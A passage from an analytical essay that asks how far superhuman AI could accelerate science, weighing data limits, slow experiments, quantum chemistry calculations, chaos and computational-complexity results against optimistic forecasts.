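The futurist Michael Anissimov separated the two claims in his reply, *Think Twice* (2013). On the claim about data, he pointed out that people have often failed to make a discovery when they had everything they needed for it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody saw a cell through one until the seventeenth century. These cases show that thought was scarce, but not that the inventors could have skipped the tests, which for a balloon needed little more than some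 cloth.

Anissimov also cites a study in which half the respondents recognised a portrait of Napoleon made of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. But they already knew what Napoleon looked like, and picking one face out of a million remembered ones takes only 20 bits. They could not have named a stranger from a portrait of the same size.

### Hypotheses that fit the same data

Bayes' rule shows when more thinking cannot help. For two hypotheses A and B and some data D:

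P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The odds of A over B after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more probable the data are under A than under B. If the data are equally probable under both, the odds don't change, as happened with the agent that never heated a sample. Statisticians say that such data do not identify the answer, and reasoning faster only gets an agent to the same odds sooner.

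Suppose that in a large set of medical records half the people have a certain disease, half have a high level of a certain protein, and 40 per cent have both. Perhaps the protein causes the disease, which develops in 80 per cent of people with a high level and 20 per cent of the rest. Or perhaps the disease raises the protein, so that 80 per cent of patients have a high level, compared with 20 per cent of healthy people. Both hypotheses predict exactly these proportions. Suppose a drug lowers the protein in everybody. If the protein is the cause, the disease rate falls from 50 to 20 per cent, and if it is only a symptom, the rate stays at 50. A trial of the drug could therefore distinguish the two hypotheses, which more records of the same kind could not do.

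Real records usually contain more than two variables, and a good analyst can sometimes find a natural experiment in them. For example, some people inherit genes that raise their level of a protein linked to a disease from birth. If they get the disease no more often than others, the protein is probably not the cause. A superhuman analyst would surely find clues in such records that everyone else had missed, but whether the data identify an answer would still depend on exactly what people recorded.

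How fast things fall depends on the strength of gravity, G, multiplied by the mass of the Earth. Doubling G and halving the mass of every star and planet would leave every fall and every orbit the same. Astronomers could therefore predict the Moon's motion without knowing the Earth's mass in kilograms. Isaac Newton guessed that the Earth was five or six times as dense as water, but longer observation of the Moon would not have confirmed this. Henry Cavendish confirmed it in 1798 by measuring the tiny pull between lead balls, which gave a density about five and a half times that of water.

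### That Alien Message

The best statement of the opposing view is *That Alien Message*, a short story that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in May 2008. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. They stop after about a month and a half, having sent 4,194,304 bits. Physicists and cryptographers study the message for the next ten years, and two kinds of theory survive. One treats the bits as a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, the other as the state of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple rules. The first 128 bits of a second message show that the objects have moved slightly and that the automaton theories are wrong. By the fifth message, the physicists are predicting almost everything they receive.

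Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of his data. An ideal reasoner with a webcam, he writes, would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its favourite theory. He accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But this limit is very generous, since the fundamental equations of physics fit on a page or two and a single webcam image holds millions of bits.

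The story also illustrates the opposite point, perhaps unintentionally. The best minds on Earth work for ten years without deciding between the two theories, then settle the question with about two minutes of new data. Later the humans get into the aliens' computer network, read the aliens' physics papers and learn "far more from their experiments than they had". They still need the aliens' laboratories to make their first nanomachines.

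titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, took the falling apple literally in 2023. A webcam records that apples accelerate downwards, but it does not record why. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the room might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, which Occam's razor does not favour. Two apples falling side by side even look like evidence against Newton, since they do not visibly move towards each other.

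Two apples do attract each other, but very weakly. If two 0.1-kilogram apples hang half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10^(−12) newtons, which would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times as much. More video would not help, because the second apple also changes the flow of air around the first, and the machine has no prior knowledge of wind. To measure such a weak attraction, Cavendish had to design an experiment with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a draught-proof enclosure.

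General relativity is harder still, because on Earth its predictions barely differ from Newton's. Its early support came from a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from starlight that bends by about half a thousandth of a degree as it passes the Sun. titotal ends by revealing that his pictures of the apple and the grass were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither theory of gravity.

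Much of this dispute is about what "consider" means. AIXI gives every computable hypothesis some weight before it sees any data, so it is already considering general relativity before the first frame, along with every wrong theory of the same length. This doesn't help an engineer, who needs to know which theory to use. Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that a reasoner can make a lot of progress by asking which theories are coherent, as Einstein did when he trusted general relativity before the eclipse measurements of 1919. But Einstein was extending theories of light and motion that were based on a century of laboratory work.

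### What the record already holds

People may still be able to learn more from the data they already have. Urbain Le Verrier reported an oddity in Mercury's orbit in 1859, but nobody explained it correctly until Einstein did in 1915, because the explanation required a new idea rather than a new measurement.

Protein structure prediction is the best modern example of progress from existing data. Biologists had been trying to predict protein structures for decades, and AlphaFold learned to do it from sequences and structures already in public databases. Some writers conclude that existing data may also be enough to work out new laws of physics or new kinds of engineering, in which case a machine could make progress even if all experiments stopped today. One reader who discussed *Think Twice* on LessWrong expected a machine to combine far more published results than any person can. Anissimov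 asked for a concrete case where this had led to a breakthrough, and protein structure prediction would now be a fair answer.

AlphaFold is a less encouraging example for cancer than it looks. It had worked examples of the problem it had to solve, in databases of well over a hundred thousand protein structures that people had measured over the course of half a century, mostly with X-rays. There is no similar collection of cancers and the treatments that cured them. Kelly was too pessimistic about what a machine can find in the literature, but AlphaFold's success with protein data is little evidence that a machine would succeed with the data we have on cancer.

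### The abstraction barrier

A machine might also have enough data but lack the concepts to use it. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn mainly from text, in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. The models are very good at recombining these concepts, but it is less clear that they could form new ones from raw measurements, as people did over thousands of years.

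Genewein and colleagues ask what a modern model could do if it were trained on just as much text, but the text contained only science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but the thought experiment removes data as well as concepts. Before Newton, nobody had recorded Mercury's anomaly or measured the spectrum of a glowing furnace, so a model might fail for lack of evidence rather than because it couldn't form new concepts. Newton's theory would be a fairer test. Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's work on falling bodies were in print by 1680, so a model trained on everything up to that date would have roughly what Newton had. Researchers could also remove one modern field from the training data,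 then give the model the problems that led people to invent that field.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a small piece of evidence for the barrier. Pal and colleagues ran a system for up to 2,000 rounds as it built a network of scientific concepts. After a few hundred rounds, the system was still adding concepts and finding distant connections between them, but the new concepts no longer took it farther from where it had started. DeBardeleben suggests that at some point an experiment may be worth more than another round.

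Genewein and colleagues offer the counterargument that even if single systems plateau near the human level, large groups of them might go far beyond it. Humans all lacked the concept of calculus until they invented it by working together, so a million copies of an AI that all lack a concept might also be able to develop it together. Training systems through interaction with the world instead of on text might also get past the plateau, but it would introduce what they call the embodied bottleneck. An AI may propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but it can confirm them only as fast as chemical reactions run and equipment can be moved. Some things, such as new organisms and the weather, are too complex to simulate precisely for long.

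### When experiments set the pace

Kelly's other claim, that new data come slowly, is easier to put into numbers. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the basic argument about parallel computers in 1967, and it applies to any job of which only a part gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. Take a 20-year research programme in which thinking, reading and writing take 60 per cent of the time (p = 0.6) and experiments take the rest. If a machine does the thinking, reading and writing 1,000 times faster (s = 1,000), the speed-up is 1 / (0.4 + 0.0006), or about 2.5. Those 12 years of work shrink to about four and a half days, but the experiments still take 8 years, so the whole programme takes just over 8 years. An infinitely fast machine would save only another four and a half days.

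| Change to the 20-year programme | Years of thinking | Years of experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 1.2 | 8 | 9.2 |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 0.01 | 8 | 8.0 |
| The same, with half the experiments unnecessary | 0.01 | 4 | 4.0 |
| The same, with the rest running four at a time | 0.01 | 1 | 1.0 |

The formula assumes that thinking and experiments alternate and that the machine runs the same experiments people would have run. The last two rows drop the second assumption, and doing so matters far more than any further gain in thinking speed.

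When all the work happens inside a computer, p is close to one and little holds the work back. DeBardeleben's example is a public table of the largest known networks in which every point has a limited number of links and lies within a limited number of steps of every other. By 7 October 2026, people had replaced records 192 times that year, improving 80 of the table's 126 entries. He cautions that older updates are incompletely documented and that the count does not prove AI was the cause. In most of science, though, the limit is that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model", as DeBardeleben puts it.

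### Fewer, parallel and faster experiments

Anissimov proposed four ways to reduce the calendar time that experiments take: run them faster, more efficiently, and in parallel, and choose better ones. He suggested that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

That is sometimes literally possible. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. Testing the compounds one at a time would take about ten years on average. It is faster to number the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and test ten mixtures at the same time. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is a one, the second every compound whose second digit is a one, and so on. After a week, the mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's number are ones. This design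 reaches Yudkowsky's limit, because nine yes-or-no tests have only 512 possible outcomes and so couldn't guarantee finding the compound.

The trick relies on knowing that exactly one compound works. If numbers 1 and 2 both work, the results point to number 3, which may do nothing. An experimenter who is less sure of the assumptions needs more tests, and people are rarely sure of them in biology.

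*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) examines AI systems that prefer simple models and take their next measurement where the leading models disagree. Both habits are good scientific practice, but together they can create a blind spot. If every model under consideration is missing the same thing, the system keeps measuring small differences between the models and never takes the measurements that would reveal what is missing, much as AIXI can stop trying an action that would have brought reward. The paper proposes spreading early measurements across wide unexplored intervals, then concentrating on whatever looks odd. The study used a controlled system with only three variables, and spreading measurements widely in a laboratory with thousands of variables would require far more of them.

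The most familiar answer is to run experiments in parallel. Anissimov describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and imagines warehouses full of such machines. With one plate of that size, a chemist could test all 1,000 compounds separately in the same week, without the binary trick. But running experiments in parallel doesn't save time when each one depends on the result of the one before. Eight one-year experiments of that kind take eight years however many laboratories take part, whereas eight independent ones could all be done in one year.

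Automated laboratories reduce the delay between steps in the chain. In a closed-loop laboratory, an AI proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, and the AI uses the result to choose the next one. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mix, heat and X-ray powders, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists objected that the X-ray analysis had not ruled out already known materials, so it didn't establish what the robots had made.

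DeBardeleben expects closed-loop laboratories to help most where people can standardise the samples, procedures and instruments, and less where research depends on a unique observation, a field campaign or a large facility. He also thinks laboratories should reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of the programme, because otherwise an efficient system might use all its capacity to refine one mistaken view.

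Better instruments can make each experiment smaller and more informative. Anissimov suggests that with better sensors, an experiment on ten cells might reveal as much as one on a million. But somebody has to build the instruments first, and one of his readers noted in the discussion of *Think Twice* that particle accelerators have no equivalent of Moore's law, the steady doubling of components on a chip. As other parts of science speed up, the slowest parts will limit how fast the rest can progress.

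Some experiments are slow because they measure a slow process. To learn whether a treatment makes mice live longer, a researcher has to wait two or three years for the mice to die. Adding a thousand mice would make the answer more precise, but it wouldn't come any sooner. A chemical marker in the blood might predict lifespan after a month, but someone must first check the marker against real lifespans. Similarly, Anissimov proposes building chemical networks that imitate a cell and run faster, but nobody would know how far to trust the imitation until they had compared it with cells. After such a check, every later experiment could use the faster method. The slow check may therefore be needed only once, and a programme that would take 20 years if every experiment were as slow as the first can end up much shorter.

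### Estimates of the overall speed-up

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays fixed. Economists ask the same kind of question about how much more a factory would produce with one more worker. Amodei called this the marginal returns to intelligence, and listed five things that can limit them: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. Kelly's two claims are the first two items on the list.

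Amodei expected AI to find ways round many of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments. He estimated that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He reasoned partly that good ideas often come long after they become possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

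A tenfold speed-up would finish the 20-year programme in two years. Since the thinking takes almost no time, the experiments would have to take two years instead of eight. That seems plausible for chemistry on robotic plates, but much less so for experiments that have to follow a mouse or a patient over time. Amodei's figure is an informed guess that depends mainly on how many slow experiments a clever researcher could avoid, and nobody has measured that number.

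Two years later his own company, Anthropic, published a more cautious calculation. *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, analysed 207,000 research sessions and built an economic model of research. Its results are scenarios, not forecasts. According to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's present abilities, and would increase at most 15- to 16-fold if AI took over every step that is not physical.

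Statistics and computer science involve less physical work than most sciences, so the maximum speedup is presumably lower in biology. By Amdahl's formula, a maximum speedup of 16 means that about 6 per cent of the work does not get faster. If that share were 20 per cent in biology, the maximum would be five, half of Amodei's figure.

In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98 per cent of the academic researchers they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) rightly notes that the answers are expectations, not observed acceleration. Liao and colleagues also found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use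 of ChatGPT for research, and they warn that gains in some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

### A growing backlog

The best evidence so far on where the bottlenecks are comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of specialised AI models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. More of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk.

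Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottlenecks are moving to physical experiments and validation, as one would expect from Amdahl's formula when thinking gets faster and experiments do not. Respondents to their survey also reported spending substantial time checking the AI's output, and a shift towards safer questions. The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and people can easily overestimate the hours a new tool saves, but people who like AI have no obvious reason to invent a backlog.

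A longer queue of hypotheses can lead to more discoveries if a laboratory can tell which ones are worth testing. Suppose a laboratory receives ten new hypotheses a month, which is as many as it can test, and one in ten is right. It makes one discovery a month. If AI raises the supply to 40 a month of the same quality, four will be right. Testing ten at random would still yield one discovery a month on average, and the backlog would grow by 30 a month. If the laboratory could pick out the four right ones, it would make four times as many discoveries with the same equipment.

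Most of the benefit therefore depends on choosing what to test. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues optimistically that even where physical experiments are the slow step, AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing earlier results with new hypotheses on a scale that no individual could match. People still do much of the choosing. For example, experts decided which hypotheses from Google's Co-Scientist, a system whose agents debate and rank biomedical ideas, to test in the laboratory. DeBardeleben also describes a recent test of automatic ranking in which the best method beat a language model acting as judge but was still far from reliable, even though the hypotheses came from published papers.

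## What can be calculated instead of measured

A laboratory can also shorten its backlog by calculating some of the answers, much as car makers now simulate many of their crash tests. Physicists have known the equations that govern the electrons and atomic nuclei in ordinary matter since the late 1920s. Solving them exactly would show how strongly a drug binds to its target before anyone had made the drug, but the exact calculation is far too large for all but the smallest systems.

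### The size of a quantum state

Describing 50 coins takes 50 numbers, one for each coin, but describing 50 quantum particles with two possible states each, up and down, takes far more. Their joint state has a separate number, called an amplitude, for every combination of ups and downs, because the particles can be correlated in ways that a list of their individual states can't describe. Two particles have four combinations and three have eight. Fifty have 2^50, or about 10^15, which would take up 18 petabytes at 16 bytes per number. A large data centre could store that, but each additional particle doubles the storage needed, and 300 particles would need about 10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

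Electrons also have positions, which take many more numbers to describe. The physicist titotal uses the example of table salt, whose smallest unit has 28 electrons. With ten grid points in each of three directions for every electron, the state has 10^84 numbers. titotal's other example, titanium dioxide, assumes a repeating unit with 1,000 electrons, but the mineral's most common form has only 76. That reduces the count from 10^3000 to 10^228, which is still too many for any computer to store.

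These counts are for a state without any pattern, but the lowest-energy states of many materials have one. Their particles are entangled mainly with close neighbours, so a compressed description can be very accurate. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) highlights a proof, released by OpenAI in October 2026, of an "area law" for a large class of two-dimensional systems. In such a system, the entanglement between a region and its surroundings grows with the length of the region's boundary, not with the number of particles inside. The area law doesn't provide a fast algorithm by itself, but it helps explain why physicists can often manage with far fewer than 2^n numbers.

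### What density functional theory gives up

The most popular shortcut discards the joint state altogether. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a system of electrons depends only on their density, meaning how much electron there is at each point in space. On the grid of the salt example, the density takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10^84. A year later Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham turned the theorem into a practical method, density functional theory (DFT), which splits the energy into four parts:

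E[n] = Tₛ[n] + ∫ v(r) n(r) dr + J[n] + E_xc[n]

Here n(r) is the electron density at the point r. Tₛ is the kinetic energy the electrons would have at this density if they did not interact. The integral adds up their attraction to the nuclei, v, and J is the energy of the electron cloud's electrical repulsion of itself. E_xc, the exchange-correlation energy, includes everything else.

With the exact E_xc, the method would give the exact energy, but nobody has a usable formula for the exact E_xc. The simplest guess, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density. It works surprisingly well for many solids but badly where the detailed correlations between electrons matter, for example when a chemical bond breaks.

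### titotal's band-gap test

In 2023 titotal used the band gap to examine how far such calculations can replace measurement. The band gap is the range of energies that no electron in a given material can have, and it determines the colour of an LED, among other things. titotal concluded that no available method could guarantee calculating a new material's gap to within 1 per cent in any practical time.

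LDA often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A better method called GW, which calculates how the surrounding electrons screen each electron's charge, takes much more computing time. titotal assumes that computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons for LDA and with the fourth power for GW. The table is based on a supercomputer with 128 processor cores on which LDA needs one minute for 100 valence electrons, the outer ones that form bonds.

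| Valence electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Even the full version of the GW method was off from the measured band gap by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

Those error figures come from a 2006 paper. In 2016 Georg Kresse's group in Vienna published a faster form of GW, whose computing time grows only with the cube of the system's size. It would cut the last entry in the table from 19,000 years to about 190. Part of the error for diamond arises because the calculation holds the atoms still. Real atoms vibrate even at absolute zero, which narrows diamond's gap by 6 or 7 per cent.

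Max Großmann and colleagues tested several versions of GW on 472 materials in 2025. One version, similar to titotal's best, overestimated the band gaps by about 15 per cent on average. A more elaborate version removed this bias and was accurate enough to help identify measurements that were probably wrong. It still doesn't guarantee an error below 1 per cent for every material, but such a guarantee would mean little where experiments disagree by more than that.

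### Learned functionals

titotal expected an obvious reply, that a superhuman AI would find better approximations, and asked how anyone could be sure of that. How accurate a calculation can be in a given time is a mathematical question, and the answer may be disappointing. titotal thought machine learning might help, but noted that most learned models imitate DFT and so can't be more accurate than DFT is.

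This limit no longer applies to every kind of model. *Open Molecules 2025*, a data set from Meta and its academic partners, contains more than 100 million DFT calculations, which took about six billion processor hours. Models trained on such data can give similar answers about 10,000 times faster, but they also reproduce DFT's errors.

Skala, which Microsoft researchers presented in June 2025, learns the missing term E_xc itself. Much of its training data came from about 77,000 energies that the researchers had calculated with slower but far more accurate methods than DFT. On a standard test of the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms, Skala's average error was about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which chemists call chemical accuracy. It needs roughly as much computation as a simple form of DFT.

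At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five. An error of 5 kilocalories per mole changes it by a factor of more than 4,000, so reducing the error from 5 to 1 greatly helps a chemist choose between two catalysts.

So titotal was too pessimistic about learning, at least for small molecules. But the computation needed for the usual accurate reference method grows with the seventh power of the size of the molecule, so doubling the size multiplies it by 128. The molecules behind those 77,000 energies had at most five atoms other than hydrogen. On a broader collection of chemical problems, Skala was only about as good as the best conventional functionals, with an average weighted error near 4 kilocalories per mole. Its published tests were also on molecules, so they provide little evidence about how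 well it predicts the band gaps of solids. A better E_xc might not be enough for band gaps, because the gap that people usually read off a DFT calculation would differ from the real one even if E_xc were exact.

Calculations don't need to be perfect to reduce the number of experiments. titotal describes how materials scientists use a rough simulation to discard 90 per cent of the candidates, a more careful one to discard 90 per cent of the rest, and so on. Three such rounds reduce 10,000 candidates to ten that somebody has to make. This screening can also give misleading results. In 2023 DeepMind reported 2.2 million new crystal structures that its system GNoME had predicted using DFT. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of those DeepMind considered most stable and found little evidence of materials that were new, credible and useful.

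titotal's last point survives any improvement in method. An exact solution for pure silicon doesn't give the band gap of a particular lump of silicon, because that depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure, which somebody has to measure. For the same reason, no amount of computation would let an AI work out the name of a user's first cat from a chat about something else.

### Chaos and its averages

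In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting conditions grows exponentially:

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the number of days the error takes to double. If d is two, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds only about 20 days of useful forecast, and measuring them a million times more precisely adds about 40. Weather may be harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, double much faster than errors in large ones. If so, each improvement in precision adds less time than the one before, and forecasts stop being useful after roughly two weeks however good the instruments are.

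Learned simulators give some reason to doubt that number. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a model trained on past weather alongside its physics-based one, and reported that the trained model was up to 20 per cent better on some measures. The same year Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, DeepMind's learned weather model, to make its forecasts as accurate as possible. The error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

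Vonich and Hakim found those starting conditions by working backwards from the weather that followed, so no forecaster could have used them. When they gave the same conditions to a different learned model, its error fell by 21 per cent at most, so much of the gain probably came from compensating for errors in GraphCast. Still, the result suggests that the two-week limit depends more on imperfect knowledge of today's weather than many had assumed.

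Chaos is also less of a problem when only averages matter. The path of any one molecule in a gas is unpredictable after a few dozen collisions, but the pressure is easy to calculate. Similarly, a drug designer usually wants to know how often a molecule leaves its target, not exactly when, and a fusion engineer needs the average heat loss from a turbulent plasma.

Calculating the averages can still take a lot of computing time, because the simulation has to run long enough for rare events to appear. A protein simulation advances in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating one millisecond, which is short for many biological processes, therefore takes about 500 billion steps, and they have to be computed in order. At a microsecond per step, about the pace of the fastest special-purpose machines, the run takes nearly six days.

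### Theorems about hard problems

Sceptics often appeal to theorems that seem to rule out efficient shortcuts in general. These theorems concern NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed list of 300 names, but no known method finds such a list much faster than trying every possible group. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

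Several problems in physics and biology are NP-hard or worse:

- A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a simplified model, each amino acid either repels water or does not, the chain lies on a grid, and the energy is lower when more of the water-repelling ones touch. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard.
- A spin glass is a material whose atoms act as small magnets with conflicting influences on one another. Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that finding the lowest-energy state of a standard three-dimensional model is NP-hard.
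- Alexei Kitaev showed around 1999 that estimating the lowest energy of interacting quantum particles is, in general, probably too hard even for a quantum computer.
- In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that a fast way to calculate the exact exchange-correlation energy for every system would solve Kitaev's problem too. If the usual conjectures are right, no perfect, all-purpose and fast version of DFT exists for anyone to discover, however intelligent.

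To prove that folding is hard, a mathematician shows how to convert an arbitrary puzzle into a chain whose best fold encodes the puzzle's solution. A program that folded every chain quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. But there is no known reason to expect living cells to contain chains that encode difficult puzzles.

There is also a physical reason to doubt that these theorems matter much for prediction. If no efficient process can find a material's lowest-energy state, the material probably won't reach it either. Window glass would have lower energy as a crystal, but its atoms are stuck in a disordered arrangement. Predicting how glass behaves requires knowing the state it actually reaches, which can be easier to calculate than the lowest-energy one.

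### AlphaFold

Predicting how a protein folds seemed hopeless even before anyone proved the problem hard. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein chain could take an enormous number of shapes. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, there would be 3^100 shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take more than 10^27 years, yet real proteins often fold within seconds. Evolution has favoured chains that fold easily into one shape, because a protein that folds unreliably is of little use to a cell.

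AlphaFold uses this, along with a second clue from evolution. It first looks up related chains from other species. If the amino acid at position 75 is small whenever the one at position 20 is large, and vice versa, the two positions probably touch, since a change in one has to make room for a change in the other. A neural network combines thousands of such clues into a consistent set of distances and angles, then places the atoms. It learned to do this from measured structures and doesn't search for the lowest energy.

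In a 2020 blind test, entrants predicted newly measured protein structures that the organisers had held back. AlphaFold's typical error in the position of the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The 1998 theorem still holds, but it mostly concerns chains whose structures biologists don't need to predict.

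AlphaFold has limits that matter for medicine. Its first predictions for human proteins were confident for only 58 per cent of the amino acids, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its most confident predictions with new X-ray data and found errors about twice as large as those in good experimental structures. Roughly one in ten of these predictions contained a serious mistake. AlphaFold also usually predicts only one shape, but many proteins work by switching between several. Researchers can't tell from the shape alone how tightly a drug will bind, how a single mutation will affect the protein's stability, or what will happen to the rest of the cell.

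Later versions also predict how proteins hold other molecules, but they sometimes make errors because they don't calculate the physics. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill altered a protein on the computer, replacing the amino acids that hold a small molecule with ones that cannot. AlphaFold 3 and similar models often put the molecule in the same place anyway. They had apparently learned where such molecules usually sit, which works well for proteins like those already measured but badly for very different ones.

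### Hard to approximate, in the worst case

One might reply that AlphaFold shows only that approximations can be good, and that for some problems even a decent approximation is too hard to find. Theorists now know this is true of a great many problems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. According to the summary in Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation would be enough.

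Each node of a network gets one of several colours, and each link has a constraint that matches each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find, because choosing a colour for one node fixes all the others. This method fails when a few constraints are faulty. According to the theorem, with enough colours it is NP-hard to distinguish a network in which some colouring satisfies 99 per cent of the constraints from one in which no colouring satisfies more than 1 per cent.

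Many other results follow. In the problem called Max Cut, the task is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. If the best division cuts 1,000 links, an algorithm that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1995 is guaranteed to cut at least 878 on average. The new theorem implies that any better guarantee is NP-hard. Theorists had previously proved this only for guarantees above 941. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whose messages Aaronson quotes, noticed that the release also contains proofs for Max Cut and similar problems without using the conjecture. She described the main proof's central construction as "alien craziness", but the proof has a Lean certificate.

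Max Cut is equivalent to finding the lowest energy of a network of small magnets in which each linked pair has less energy when the two point in opposite directions. The theorem that limits approximations to Max Cut therefore applies to something like a material, but it limits only guarantees that cover every possible network, including ones designed to be difficult. In 2019 Andrea Montanari analysed a famous model of a spin glass in which the strengths of the links are random. Under an assumption that most specialists believe, he proved that a fast algorithm almost always gets as close to the lowest energy as desired. A problem can therefore be hard to approximate in the worst case but easy in the typical one, and no general theorem establishes which kind a tumour or a reactor wall resembles.

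Disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 also illustrated the gap between theory and practice. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis held that, in the worst case, deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be made true takes time that grows exponentially with n. A day after OpenAI released its disproof, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another.

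OpenAI's algorithm has not made software faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own choices of parameters that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Engineers still use solvers that routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, as they did when most theorists believed the hypothesis.

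Proofs of hardness can be just as remote from practice. The proofs that VP differs from VNP show that the permanent of a table of numbers, a close relative of the determinant, has no formula-like circuit of polynomial size. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's version shows the number of operations for an n-by-n table must grow at least like exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c. If c were one, the lower bound for a table with 1,000 rows would be about 500,000 operations, which is fewer than the million numbers in the table.

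P versus NP, the question of whether every problem in NP has a fast solution, was still open in early December 2026. An answer might not settle much for engineers. Computational Complexity points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while solvers and neural nets "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

### Whether anyone can predict what ASI could solve

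Genewein and colleagues write in *From AGI to ASI* that questions such as whether a superintelligence would cure all diseases or achieve fusion power "cannot be answered today". Extrapolating from present abilities quickly becomes very uncertain. Theoretical limits are certain but tend to be irrelevant, because approximate methods often get most of the benefit with a small part of the effort.

In chess, for example, perfect play would require searching the whole tree of possible moves, which is too large for any computer, so even ASI will not play provably perfect chess. It would still beat every human player, since programs that examine a tiny part of the tree already do.

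They add that a negative result would matter in practice only if it identified problems that are hard and also lack good approximate solutions, and that theory has much less to offer on such problems. The Unique Games theorem has since identified a large family of them, but it covers only the worst case, so their conclusion stands.

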